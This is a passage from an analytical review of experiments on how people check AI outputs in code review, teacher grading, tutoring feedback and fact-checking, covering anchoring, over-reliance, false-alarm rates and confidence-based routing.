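Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers concentrated on the places the AI had pointed out. Their main evidence is that the unassisted group commented on 484 distinct lines, while the group with GPT-4's review commented on 371. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in both groups, so the second total was lower because reviewers in that group overlapped more in the lines they commented on. In the Java program for converting numbers, for example, three unassisted reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues among three reviewers who had GPT-4's list.

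This overlap matters when two people check the same AI grade, because the second reviewer will add less if both start from the same list. It is weaker evidence that reviewers' attention narrowed, because everyone who keeps the same seven comments will overlap on those lines, however carefully they read the rest of the program.

The number of issues reviewers added themselves is more informative. In the group with GPT-4's review, the average final review had 11.8 issues, of which 7.1 came from the AI, so reviewers added 4.7. In the group with the complete review, they added 5.6 by the same calculation. Unassisted reviewers listed 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted, so they found roughly 5.7 others. These rough figures suggest that developers who had a complete list of the planted issues still found about as many other problems as developers without help, though that list had only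 four comments on average. With GPT-4's longer list, reviewers added fewer issues, perhaps because they searched less or because GPT-4 had already named some of what they would have found.

The planted issues allow a more precise check. Suppose reviewers keep the 42% that GPT-4 found and find half of the other 58%, the same rate as unassisted reviewers. They would then have found 71% of the planted issues, not 50%.

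The shortfall could have arisen because reviewers searched less for what the AI had missed, as Tufano and colleagues believe, or because GPT-4 and the developers tended to find the same issues. In the extreme case, reviewers would have found everything on GPT-4's list without help, and they would finish with 50% even if they searched the whole program as thoroughly as before. The overall percentages fit both explanations. A test that could separate them would compare how often reviewers with and without GPT-4's review found the issues missing from it.

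Chance is also a factor with so few reviews. In the study's statistical model, GPT-4's review left the odds of finding a planted issue almost unchanged, but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half the odds to twice the odds. If developers find 50% of planted issues without the review, their true detection rate with it would be between 33% and 66%. A rise to 71% therefore looks unlikely, but a worthwhile improvement or a serious loss remains possible. Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may be too small.

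Comments also show only where reviewers wrote something, which may differ from where they looked. Eye tracking could help show where they looked. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used it in an experiment on code with planted faults, but the experiment varied whether parts of the code were labeled as AI-written and did not give anyone an AI review.

An earlier experiment with human comments suggests the opposite. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers each review a code change that contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from a previous reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the other bug of that type and to distract them from the third bug.

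In one of the two code changes, the comment warned that a method would fail if it received an empty ("null") value. Developers rarely check for this because they assume that whoever calls the method has done so. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the other bug of this type, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. Fourteen developers in each group found the bug of a different type, and the difference in rates could easily be due to chance. In the other code change, the comment was about a type of bug that developers normally look for, and it had no detectable effect on whether they found either type of bug. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as reminders and do not keep reviewers from noticing other problems.

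The groups were too small to rule out distraction. In the first code change, detection of the different bug fell from 82% to 67%, which would matter in practice if the drop were real. One comment is also easier to ignore than nine. But the reminder effect was large, and it is relevant to itemized grades. A criterion that graders would not normally think of, such as whether a student stated the units, may prompt reviewers to look for that kind of error elsewhere in the answer. The benefit would depend on which criteria are listed, and their order might matter too. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first.

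### What it means that reviewers kept a comment

Tufano and colleagues report that reviewers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had identified, and they take this as a sign that reviewers considered those issues valid. They also report that the average GPT-4 review had 8.8 issues, of which reviewers kept 7.1, or 81%. They do not explain why the two percentages differ.

The gap between 81% and 89% may come from two ways of averaging. Suppose one reviewer keeps all 4 issues on a short list and another keeps 10 of 14 on a long one. Averaging the two percentages gives 86%, while dividing the 14 issues kept by the 18 supplied gives 78%. Both published figures could therefore be right if reviewers deleted a larger share of the issues on longer lists. Or the 89% may include the complete reviews, from which people deleted almost nothing, since the average of 81% and 100% is about 90%. Without the figures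 for each review, it is safest to say that reviewers kept between 81% and 89% of the AI's issues. The difference matters because it means they rejected either 11% or 19%, and rejections show whether a reviewer is checking.

Neither figure measures accuracy. GPT-4 found 42% of about four planted issues, so on average fewer than two of the 8.8 issues it reported can have been planted. The other seven or so had no reference label. Outside developers rated them for severity, but the lowest rating meant that an issue did not have to be fixed, and the scale had no rating for an issue that did not exist. Reviewers may therefore have kept some hallucinated flaws and deleted some correct comments. The study does not report a false-alarm rate for the final reviews or how often reviewers caught the AI's mistakes.

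Every comment in the complete review was correct, and reviewers kept an average of 4.0 out of 4. In terms of grade checking, their false-alarm rate was close to zero, but so would be the rate of someone who approved everything unread. To rule out the possibility that reviewers did this, the researchers would have had to add some false comments to the list.

Keeping a comment also created no work for these reviewers, because nobody had to act on it. Developers are choosier when they have to change their code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. A teacher who approves a "not met" is in the same position as the experiment's reviewers, because the student bears the consequences if it is wrong.

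### Checking takes as long as finding

The AI reviews saved no time. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without help and 56 or 57 minutes with it, though these differences were not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements as clearly wrong. Tufano and colleagues attribute the lack of time savings to reviewers having to read each comment, understand it and check it against the code, even if it is correct. Developers who received the complete review spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who started from nothing.

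Reviewers submitted planted issues at a faster rate when they had the complete review. They submitted all four in 57 minutes, or one every 14 minutes, while unassisted reviewers found about two in 42 minutes, or one every 21. The labelers who had AI critiques of summaries also produced more in the same time. These results would disappoint a department that hopes to reduce its marking hours, but might satisfy one that wants more thorough marking in the same hours.

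Confidence did not change significantly either. Reviewers who submitted every planted issue rated their confidence at 3.8 out of 5, while those who missed about half of them rated it at 3.5. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence comes from understanding a program, and that a list of problems points to places in the program without helping reviewers understand it. The reviewers' confidence ratings gave little indication of how much they had missed. Someone checking an itemized grade may also be unable to tell whether the list is complete.

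### Showing the AI review last

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers review the code themselves before reading the AI's comments. The AI then can't influence the first search, and its comments can still reveal something the reviewer missed. The researchers acknowledge that this would not save time.

The benefit of having developers search the code before seeing GPT-4's review depends on how much their findings overlap with GPT-4's, which the data don't show. Suppose a reviewer finds half of the planted issues alone, then reads GPT-4's review, which identifies 42% of them, and accepts every correct comment. The reviewer would end up with 50% of the issues if GPT-4 found only ones the reviewer had already found, 71% if the two searches were independent, and 92% if they didn't overlap. The new order should therefore help if seeing GPT-4's list first had narrowed the developers' search,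 but it would add a step without adding detections if GPT-4 found the same issues as the developers.

To test the recommendation by Tufano and colleagues, researchers would have to give some reviewers the AI's comments first and others the same comments last, then count the planted errors each group caught. In the closest study so far, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two versions of an AI tool on real code. One showed a complete AI review at the start, and the other responded only when asked. Developers generally preferred the first, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. That is roughly the opposite of the recommendation, but it concerns what developers like, and a tool that responds on request can still influence someone who consults it early. *From Human-Centric to Agentic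 Code Review* (2026) uses records of real projects and sorts code changes by whether people or AI systems commented first. But teams may choose the order according to how difficult or urgent a change is, so a difference in outcomes may not be caused by the order.

OpenAI's test of CriticGPT on "flawless" answers also put the person first, but it had no group that saw the critique first.

For grading, the recommendation means that the teacher marks the whole answer and then compares the result with the AI's grade. The AI becomes a second marker, and the teacher does as much work as before and must also settle disagreements. That may be reasonable for a final exam, but for weekly homework it would defeat the purpose of having an AI grade the work. The format of the AI's grade would also serve a different purpose, because the teacher would already have a grade to compare it with. A holistic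 grade can be compared at once but shows only that the two grades differ, while an itemized grade shows where they differ.

### A verdict with and without reasons

Tufano and colleagues used an early AI for code review, and controlled experiments with newer ones are scarce. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that review code, still relied on their experiment for its warning against trusting AI reviews too much. Incomplete lists remain common, at least in developers' experience. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time, though they could only count the failures they had noticed.

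One recent experiment comes close to comparing holistic and itemized review. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, recruited 34 people online who said they could program in Python. Only about half had jobs as developers. Each participant decided whether to accept or reject nine small changes to a public collection of Python programs, with advice from GPT-4o. For three of the changes, they saw only the AI's verdict, "accept" or "reject". For another three, they also saw its reasons in a list of 5 to 10 comments, each with a heading. For the last three, the researchers also highlighted passages in the code, and participants could point at a passage to see a longer explanation of the comment.

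| What participants saw | Followed the AI's verdict | Trust (1 to 5) | Seconds per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 66.7% | 3.41 | 164 |
| Verdict and comments | 89.2% | 3.77 | 148 |
| Verdict, comments and detailed explanations | 77.5% | 3.99 | 166 |

Participants followed the AI's verdict much more often when it came with a list of comments, and they trusted the AI more with full explanations than with none. Only these two differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust was highest when participants had both the comments and the detailed explanations, but they followed the verdict less often than with the comments alone. The time differences could be due to chance.

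All of the AI's verdicts matched the decisions of the project's maintainers. If those decisions serve as the reference labels, every participant who disagreed with the AI overturned a correct verdict, so the false-alarm rates were 33% with the verdict alone, 11% with comments and 23% with full explanations. These rates are so high that, by the condition derived earlier, even participants who caught every wrong verdict would reduce the number of errors only if the AI was wrong in more than 25% of cases with the verdict alone, 10% with comments and 18% with full explanations.

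The label is debatable because maintainers can reject a change for reasons that are invisible in the code, such as somebody else having already fixed the problem. Participants also had no stake in the project, and professional reviewers who know their own code should overturn fewer correct decisions. A fault in the random assignment made some changes appear too often in certain conditions, so part of the difference between conditions may come from the changes themselves.

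More importantly, none of the AI's verdicts were wrong, so the experiment did not measure error detection. The comments may have helped participants understand why a verdict was right, in which case they might also help people recognize a wrong one. Or they may simply have been persuasive. If participants who saw comments had also followed 89% of wrong verdicts, they would have caught only 11% of the errors, fewer than those who saw the verdict alone and resisted it more often. Gao and colleagues suggest an experiment that would settle this by pairing each level of explanation with both correct and flawed advice.

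The time participants spent on each change gives some reason to suspect that the AI's comments persuaded them. The comments averaged 320 words, which takes about 80 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, a normal speed for prose. But participants spent no more time on these changes than on those with a one-word verdict. Either they skimmed the comments, or they read them and spent less time on the code, which left less time to check the AI's reasons against it.

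Some participants did examine the AI's reasoning. All the written responses that expressed doubt about it came from the condition with full explanations. One participant in that condition noticed that the AI's argument for rejecting a change seemed to contradict its verdict, and accepted the change. An itemized grade is supposed to help people spot such contradictions, and in the example of the −j/4 coefficient, doing so would have led to the right correction. Here it led the participant to accept a change that the maintainers had rejected. An AI can explain a correct verdict badly, so a reviewer who judges only the explanation will sometimes overturn correct verdicts.

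### Wrong suggestions in complex code

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision of it. The revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

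Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label made no statistically supported difference, which gives some reason to think that findings about human comments, such as those of Spadini and colleagues, also apply to AI comments. Participants judged a ready-made revision that they could accept in one step, which is closer to approving a verdict on a criterion than to searching a program for bugs. If the result holds for grading, teachers will approve more wrong verdicts on long or complex answers than on simple ones, even with the same list of criteria.

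## Experiments with teachers and tutors shown wrong AI grades

The programmers in Gao and colleagues' experiment had no errors to catch because every AI verdict was correct. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) instead showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers an incorrect grade alongside a correct list in every case.

### A wrong total beside a correct list

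Each teacher read one student's answers to an exercise in their own field, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. The exercise had five parts, and a bullet-point list marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Teachers also saw an initial grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers had chosen this grade but told each teacher, at random, that it came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

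About half of the teachers saw a list with four correct answers. At two points per answer, the fair grade was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw a list with one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Teachers could find the right total by doubling the number of correct answers. This resembles the mistake described earlier, in which every criterion verdict is right and only the total is wrong, but here the list came with the student's work and apparently wasn't presented as the initial grader's own reasoning.

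Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair grade, in either direction. A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3 points, and one who fully corrected it had a gap of 0.

| First grade | Fair grade | Mean gap, "colleague" | Mean gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

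Many teachers evidently did not count and double. When the original grade was too harsh, the mean gap after review was 46% of the original error if the grade was attributed to a colleague and 53% if it was attributed to an AI. When the grade was too lenient, the mean gap was 64% for a colleague and 60% for an AI.

These percentages don't measure how many teachers missed the error, because different sets of grades can produce the same mean gap. The gap would be 1.38 if 46% of teachers had kept the 5 and everyone else had entered an 8, which would mean that 54% detected the error. It would also be 1.38 if every teacher had raised the grade to about 6.6, which would mean that everyone noticed the grade was too low but nobody corrected it fully. The paper's description of the grades doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. It cites clusters of grades "at the benchmark grade" as evidence that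 teachers anchored on the suggestion, but elsewhere in the paper the benchmark is the fair grade, and a cluster there would mean that many teachers had corrected the error completely.

### How much of the gap was anchoring

Part of the explanation is probably that the suggested grade of 5 pulled teachers' grades toward it, even though they had everything they needed to ignore it. But the experiment had no group that graded the work without a suggested grade, so we don't know how close to 8 or 2 those teachers would have come.

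Some teachers would have missed the fair grade even without anchoring. A teacher might give partial credit for wrong answers. At half a point for each, the student with one correct answer gets a 4, two points above the fair grade, and the student with four correct answers gets an 8.5, only half a point above. Teachers also told the researchers that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when grading. Such generosity could explain why the gaps were larger for the lenient grade than for the harsh one.

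It explains the harsh case less well. A generous teacher has no reason to give a student who answered four out of five questions correctly a grade well below 8, although any grades of 9 or 10 would also have added to the gap. The harsh case is therefore the better evidence that the suggested total held grades down.

Low effort is another possible reason. The survey had 21 questions and took a median of 7.2 minutes, the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, and no real student's grade was at stake. But a teacher with 60 scripts to approve in one evening may not take much more care.

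The list is the most interesting part of the experiment for comparing formats, but every teacher had it, so the experiment can't show whether it widened or narrowed the gap. A teacher who saw only the 5 and the student's answers might have trusted the 5 more, or might have had to grade the answers personally and come closer to the right total. To find out, the researchers would have had to hide the list from some of the teachers.

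The list also contained no mistakes, so the experiment does not measure how well people find errors in such a list. Reviewers of an itemized AI grade have to find the wrong criterion verdicts among the right ones, whereas these teachers only had to add up verdicts they could take as given. The experiment does show that reviewers who have accurate verdicts on every part of the work can still get the total wrong when they are also shown a wrong total.

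Adding up the total in code would prevent that error, but the total would still be wrong if one of the verdicts was wrong. Seeing the total may then make reviewers less inclined to reconsider the verdicts behind it, so a cautious designer might hide it until the reviewer has checked the whole list. Goulas and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

A number that isn't a grade can also shift teachers' marks. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) had 214 university teachers mark the same course paper, accompanied by a made-up report from an AI-text detector that put the share of AI-written content at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw 87% gave the paper lower marks overall and lower ratings for originality, language and logical structure, so rating each quality separately did not prevent the number from affecting the ratings.

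This is only partly anchoring, since a teacher who suspects that a machine wrote the paper has some reason to lower the mark for originality. The teacher has less reason to lower the mark for logical structure, because the argument is the same whoever wrote it. In some versions of the report, Du and colleagues also highlighted four conventional but faultless sentences in red, which affected how teachers rated the language. The study used a single paper and two extreme percentages, so these effects may differ in size with ordinary reports.

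### Harsh and lenient errors under two labels

The main finding from Greece is that teachers left a harsh grade further from the fair grade when they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it. Before any adjustment, the average gap was 0.20 points, or 14%, larger for grades labeled as the AI's. The difference rose to 0.26 points when Goulas and colleagues adjusted for each teacher's county and subject, and to 0.30 when they also adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and how leniently the teacher had graded an earlier exercise. The 22% in the paper's abstract comes from the last figure.

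Adjustment is legitimate in a randomized experiment and usually makes an estimate more precise, but the 22% figure depends on it, and the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 36%. The label mattered much less than the error. When the harsh grade carried a colleague's name, the average teacher still ended up almost 1.4 points from the fair grade, and the AI label added at most half a point.

For lenient grades, the difference between the labels could easily have been due to chance, but the label may still have had an effect. The interval is wide enough to include both the 0.30-point increase found for harsh grades and a decrease twice that size.

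The evidence that the effect differs between harsh and lenient grades is weaker than the evidence for an effect with harsh grades alone. Goulas and colleagues report that the two cases differed significantly in a model that combined them. But the two adjusted differences are 0.41 points apart, which is only about 1.4 standard errors if we treat them as independent, and that would not be significant. A combined model can be more precise than this rough calculation.

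The plan that the researchers filed in advance gives another reason for caution. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), their entry in the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials, describes two groups of 300 teachers, one for each label. The public entry doesn't mention separate analyses for harsh and lenient errors, though the registry allows researchers to keep some details private. The split matters a great deal because, across both directions, the AI label widened the gap by only about 0.1 points on average, which is well within the range of chance by the same rough method.

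The paper's statement that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" compares the two labels, not lenient mistakes with harsh ones. Under either label, teachers ended up further from the fair grade when the suggestion was too lenient than when it was too harsh. The students' work differed between the lenient and harsh cases, so this comparison is less well controlled than the one between labels, but it gives no reason to think that reviewers can be relied on to catch an AI's overgenerous grades.

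A school that relies on student complaints to find errors would also get a sample skewed toward harsh grading. Students who got a 5 have a reason to object if they deserved an 8, but not if they deserved a 2. Catching lenient errors therefore depends more on the reviewer, and those errors had the larger gaps.

### Which teachers deferred, and why

For harsh grades, the difference between the labels was 0.46 points for teachers under 51, 0.44 for those with a master's or doctoral degree, 0.53 for humanities teachers and 0.49 for those who rated their own technological literacy highly. The difference was small and could have been zero for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their technological literacy lower. Men and women did not differ significantly. None of the groups showed a significant difference for lenient grades.

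A significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another don't establish a significant difference between the groups. Some of the intervals overlap, including those for younger and older teachers, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution. Monash University, which employs one of the researchers, was less cautious in its announcement. *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* described younger, better-educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The published estimates don't show that, because they compare an AI's grade with a colleague's within each group. Younger teachers could have a large difference because they were especially quick to overrule a colleague, while treating the AI's grade much as older teachers did.

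Goulas and colleagues also looked for psychological reasons for the label's effect. After entering a grade, teachers rated the first grader's ability, fairness, good intent and responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for the grade. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. In the harsh case, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares overlap, since they add up to 120%. The researchers think teachers let a strict AI's grade stand because the AI seems competent.

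The order of the questions is one problem with this account. The researchers asked for the ratings after the grade so that the ratings could not influence it, but the grade could then have influenced the ratings. A teacher who has just left a 5 in place may justify that decision by rating the grader as able. The researchers call the analysis suggestive and not fully causal.

A second problem, which is harder to explain away, is that the explanation as it stands conflicts with teachers' ratings of the grader's ability. Perceived competence could cause deference to the AI only if the AI label made the grader seem more competent. But the paper reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, with a smaller difference in the harsh one. If the label lowered perceived ability, a positive effect through ability would mean that teachers who thought less of the grader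 stayed further from the fair grade, which is the opposite of deferring to competence. Perhaps the statistical adjustments changed the sign of the difference.

Harsh AI grades influenced teachers even though they had low opinions of AI. On a scale from −5 to +5, they rated their willingness to let AI grade at −1.0 on average. Megalokonomou said in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Asking reviewers whether they trust the AI is therefore a poor substitute for counting the errors they correct.

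### Tutors and crowdworkers judging praise

Every grade in the Greek experiment was wrong, so a teacher who rejected everything would have done well, and the experiment could not measure how often teachers reject correct grades. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, mixed right and wrong AI verdicts and also varied the explanation. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 workers from the online platform Prolific to judge whether a tutor's message to a student was effective praise. Participants had learned guidelines beforehand under which praise should be specific and credit the student's effort, so "good job" alone would not qualify.

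This task is similar to checking the verdict on one criterion. Participants judged 20 messages in each of five conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's verdict alone, with the verdict and a written reason, with the verdict and highlighted words in the message, and with all three. In each condition with AI, four of the 20 verdicts were wrong. Two experienced tutors set the reference labels, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements.

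Each pair of figures in the table gives the tutors first and the Prolific workers second.

| What participants saw | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong | Wrong answers when the AI was right | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% / 54% | 25% / 22% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Verdict only | 66% / 76% | 21% / 13% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Verdict and written reason | 75% / 80% | 16% / 12% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
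| Verdict and highlighting | 65% / 79% | 20% / 10% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Verdict, reason and highlighting | 72% / 84% | 16% / 8% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

For participants who saw a verdict, the first percentage column shows over-reliance, and the detection rate is 100% minus that figure. The second percentage column shows the false-alarm rate. Tutors who saw only the verdict therefore caught 34% of the AI's errors and overturned 21% of its correct verdicts.

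The top row shows that over-reliance figures need a baseline. Without any AI, tutors were wrong about 52% of the messages that the AI had misjudged, so those messages must have been hard to judge. Seeing the AI's wrong verdict raised the tutors' error rate by 14 points, to 66%, and the Prolific workers' by 22 points. Without the no-AI condition, researchers might have attributed the whole 66% to deference.

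Written reasons made participants agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right. In the two conditions with reasons, tutors followed wrong verdicts about 8 percentage points more often than in the two conditions without them, and overturned correct ones about 5 points less often. For the Prolific workers, the differences were about 4 and 2 points. Both effects were statistically significant when the two groups were combined. Highlighting had no detectable effect on either kind of error.

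Gao and colleagues' results left open whether explanations inform reviewers or merely persuade them. Here they seem to have persuaded rather than informed. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well tutors told good verdicts from bad ones, was about 0.4 for tutors who saw only the verdict and 0.3 for those who also saw a written reason, calculated roughly from the group averages. Informative reasons would have raised it. Without AI, tutors' sensitivity was about 0.6, if each answer that contradicted the verdict the AI would have given is counted as an objection.

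Participants made the AI's results worse in every condition. The AI was right 80% of the time, and people who reviewed its verdicts were right 70 to 77% of the time. By the rule derived earlier, when 20% of verdicts are wrong, the detection rate must be more than four times the false-alarm rate for review to improve accuracy. Here it was at most about twice as high. For every 100 verdicts, tutors who saw no explanation would correct about 7 wrong ones and change about 16 right ones to wrong. Tutors who saw written reasons would correct 5 and change 12 or 13 to wrong.

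This means that reasons can improve the final verdicts while making reviewers worse at catching errors. Tutors were right 70.3% of the time with the verdict alone and 72.6% with a written reason, because they gave up more bad corrections than good ones. The researchers found no significant effect of explanations on accuracy, so the gain may not be real. It also depends on how often the AI errs. If tutors' detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, written reasons would do more harm than good once more than about 36% of verdicts were wrong. (Later evidence shows how often real AI graders err.)

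Participants spent 6 or 7 seconds on a message when they had only a verdict and 10 to 13 seconds when they also had a reason or highlighting, but the extra time did not help them catch more errors. The programmers in Gao and colleagues' study had not slowed down when given explanations.

Tutors followed fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts than Prolific workers did, but they also overturned more of its correct ones. Since most verdicts were correct, the tutors' overall accuracy with AI was lower, at 71% against 75%. Chen, Li and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise, although the tutors were not measurably better at the task without AI, when they were right 70% of the time and the Prolific workers 71%. The tutors were also younger, at 22 years old on average against 39. The result is evidence about people who have been trained for a job and perhaps trust their own judgment because of it,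 but not about how clearly more skilled reviewers would behave.

This result also doesn't contradict the finding that better-educated Greek teachers deferred more, because that finding compared an AI's grade with a colleague's, and nobody in this experiment saw a colleague's verdict. The two experiments also can't be combined to compare how people handle harsh and lenient errors. In each condition here, three of the AI's four errors were harsh, marking effective praise as ineffective, and one was lenient, but the over-reliance figures pool all four.

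Two features of the design probably affected how much participants deferred to the AI. It was always right on the first five messages, so that people would not lose confidence in it early. Each message was also short enough to judge in a few seconds, which made it easy to form an independent opinion. A reviewer cannot judge a criterion verdict on a long essay that quickly, and might rely even more on the written reason.

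### A trial that includes teachers without an AI grade

Goulas and colleagues have since registered an experiment that would fill some of the gaps in their first one. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025, trial AEARCTR-0016662), schoolteachers grade several short pieces of student work under one of three conditions: no AI grade, an AI grade, or the same AI grade with a one-sentence reason and some context about the task and rubric. Some of the AI's grades are wrong. The researchers hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers, 500 per condition, and planned to finish by the end of January 2026. They do not appear to have published results as of early October 2026.

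The condition without an AI grade would show how teachers grade on their own, so the study could measure how much a suggested grade changes their grading. Including both right and wrong AI grades would allow it to measure a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. If each teacher saw one wrong grade, 500 teachers per condition would be enough to find a difference of about 9 percentage points in detection most of the time. The plan describes random assignment by piece of work in one place and by teacher in another, and this choice affects the 9-point figure.

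Even with results, the trial would provide little evidence about itemized grades. A score with a one-sentence reason is still a holistic grade, and the rubric context describes the criteria without giving the AI's verdict on each. The third condition also adds the context and the reason together, so the researchers could not tell which one changed teachers' grades.

Two later trials from the same team also have no published results. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten work, a third of them without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot and a third with an assistant made either fair or harsh. The trial could show whether a harsh AI also lowers grades for real work, where no list shows the right answer, but it has no lenient assistant for comparison. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Does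 AI training increase teacher productivity?*, planned to give 300 teachers three weeks of training in overseeing AI and another 300 the same amount of training in other digital tools, then show both groups AI grades of varying strictness.

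## Experiments that vary how much of the AI's reasoning reviewers see

Written reasons made the tutors in Chen, Li and colleagues' experiment follow the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. An AI can also show reviewers other information, such as the evidence it found, its verdict on each part or its confidence. Researchers have varied this information mostly in fact-checking experiments.

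No published experiment appears to have had people check the same AI grades in both itemized and holistic form. The teacher trial that Goulas and colleagues registered will not make this comparison either, because its AI gives a single score, with or without a reason. One small grading study comes fairly close.

### Staged and summarized explanations

In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) built an AI grader for primary school mathematics in Singapore that imitates the steps of a human marker. It finds the relevant part of the rubric, picks out the evidence in the pupil's answer, checks that evidence against the marking guidelines and proposes marks. It then gets a second opinion, resolves any disagreement and labels its confidence high or low. Fourteen experienced teachers decided whether to leave grading to it. Some explanations set out the grader's steps in stages, and others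 summarized them.

The positive likelihood ratio was 11.5 for staged explanations and 4.60 for summarized ones. This ratio is how often people give a signal when they should, divided by how often they give it when they should not. Staged explanations are better whether the signal is an objection to a grade or a decision to trust the AI. If it is an objection, the ratio is the D/F of the condition derived earlier, and review would reduce errors if more than 8% of grades were wrong with staged explanations, or more than 18% with summaries. If it is a decision to trust the AI, teachers who saw staged explanations were 11.5 times as likely to trust a correct grade as a wrong one.

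With 14 teachers, though, such a ratio can depend on a handful of mistakes, and a rise in the false-alarm rate from 8% to 16% would halve it. A summary of the grading steps also gives reviewers more than a bare score, so the study compares two ways of explaining a grade rather than an itemized grade with a holistic one.

Uma and colleagues also held a workshop in which five teachers marked answers while thinking aloud. Two teachers each took a mark off the same answer, one because the units were missing and the other because the units were missing and the pupil had written the number in the wrong form. Comparing their marks would not have revealed this difference, because the marks were the same. The two teachers then saw an answer with the right units but the number in the wrong form. The first teacher gave it full marks, which a senior teacher ruled was a mistake.

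### Fact checks split into claims

The largest experiments on what to show reviewers come from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers the company's Gemini chatbot gave to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference label.

The researchers also trained an AI to check the sentences. It splits each sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations, and then gives a reason and a verdict for each claim. In the paper's example, one claim is that strawberries contain vitamin C and another is that they supply a significant share of the recommended daily amount. For the second, the AI quotes one source for an adult's daily need (40 mg) and another for the amount in 100 g of strawberries (58.8 mg). The AI calls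 a sentence accurate only if it judges every claim in it accurate.

This output is very similar to an itemized grade, except that the AI writes its own criteria for each sentence, and a sentence fails if it fails any one of them. The raters' task was less similar because they judged the sentence as a whole, so the experiments do not show how often they noticed a wrong verdict on a single claim.

The raters were online workers selected for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They could search the web themselves. On their own, they were correct on 75.1% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several raters was correct on 80.6%. The AI was correct on 87.7%.

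### Sending people the doubtful cases

People could still improve on the AI if they judged only the sentences where its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and measured confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave the majority verdict. They accepted the AI's verdict when confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on only 60.5% of those, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

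Routing helps because the condition for useful review is easier to meet when the AI is wrong more often. Across all the sentences, the AI was wrong 12.3% of the time, so reviewers' detection rate would have to be more than seven times their false-alarm rate. Among the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI was wrong 39.5% of the time, so the detection rate would only have to be about 1.5 times the false-alarm rate. People who make far too many mistakes to review every verdict can therefore still help where the AI is close to guessing.

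The drawback is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. By rough calculation from the published percentages, the AI made 236 errors, and about 125 of them were among the sentences that never reached a person. Even perfect raters could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cutoff on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may make the result look slightly better than it would on new sentences. (Courses that route uncertain grades to teachers come up in the next section.)

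### Nine forms of help

Jain and colleagues then gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and a tenth group no help, with about 72 raters in each group. The next table shows how often individual raters were right about the 280 doubtful sentences. The paper's text gives exact accuracies for both cases only for raters with no help and those with quotations. Values with "about", "at least" or a range are estimates from the paper's regression results and other published figures.

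| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
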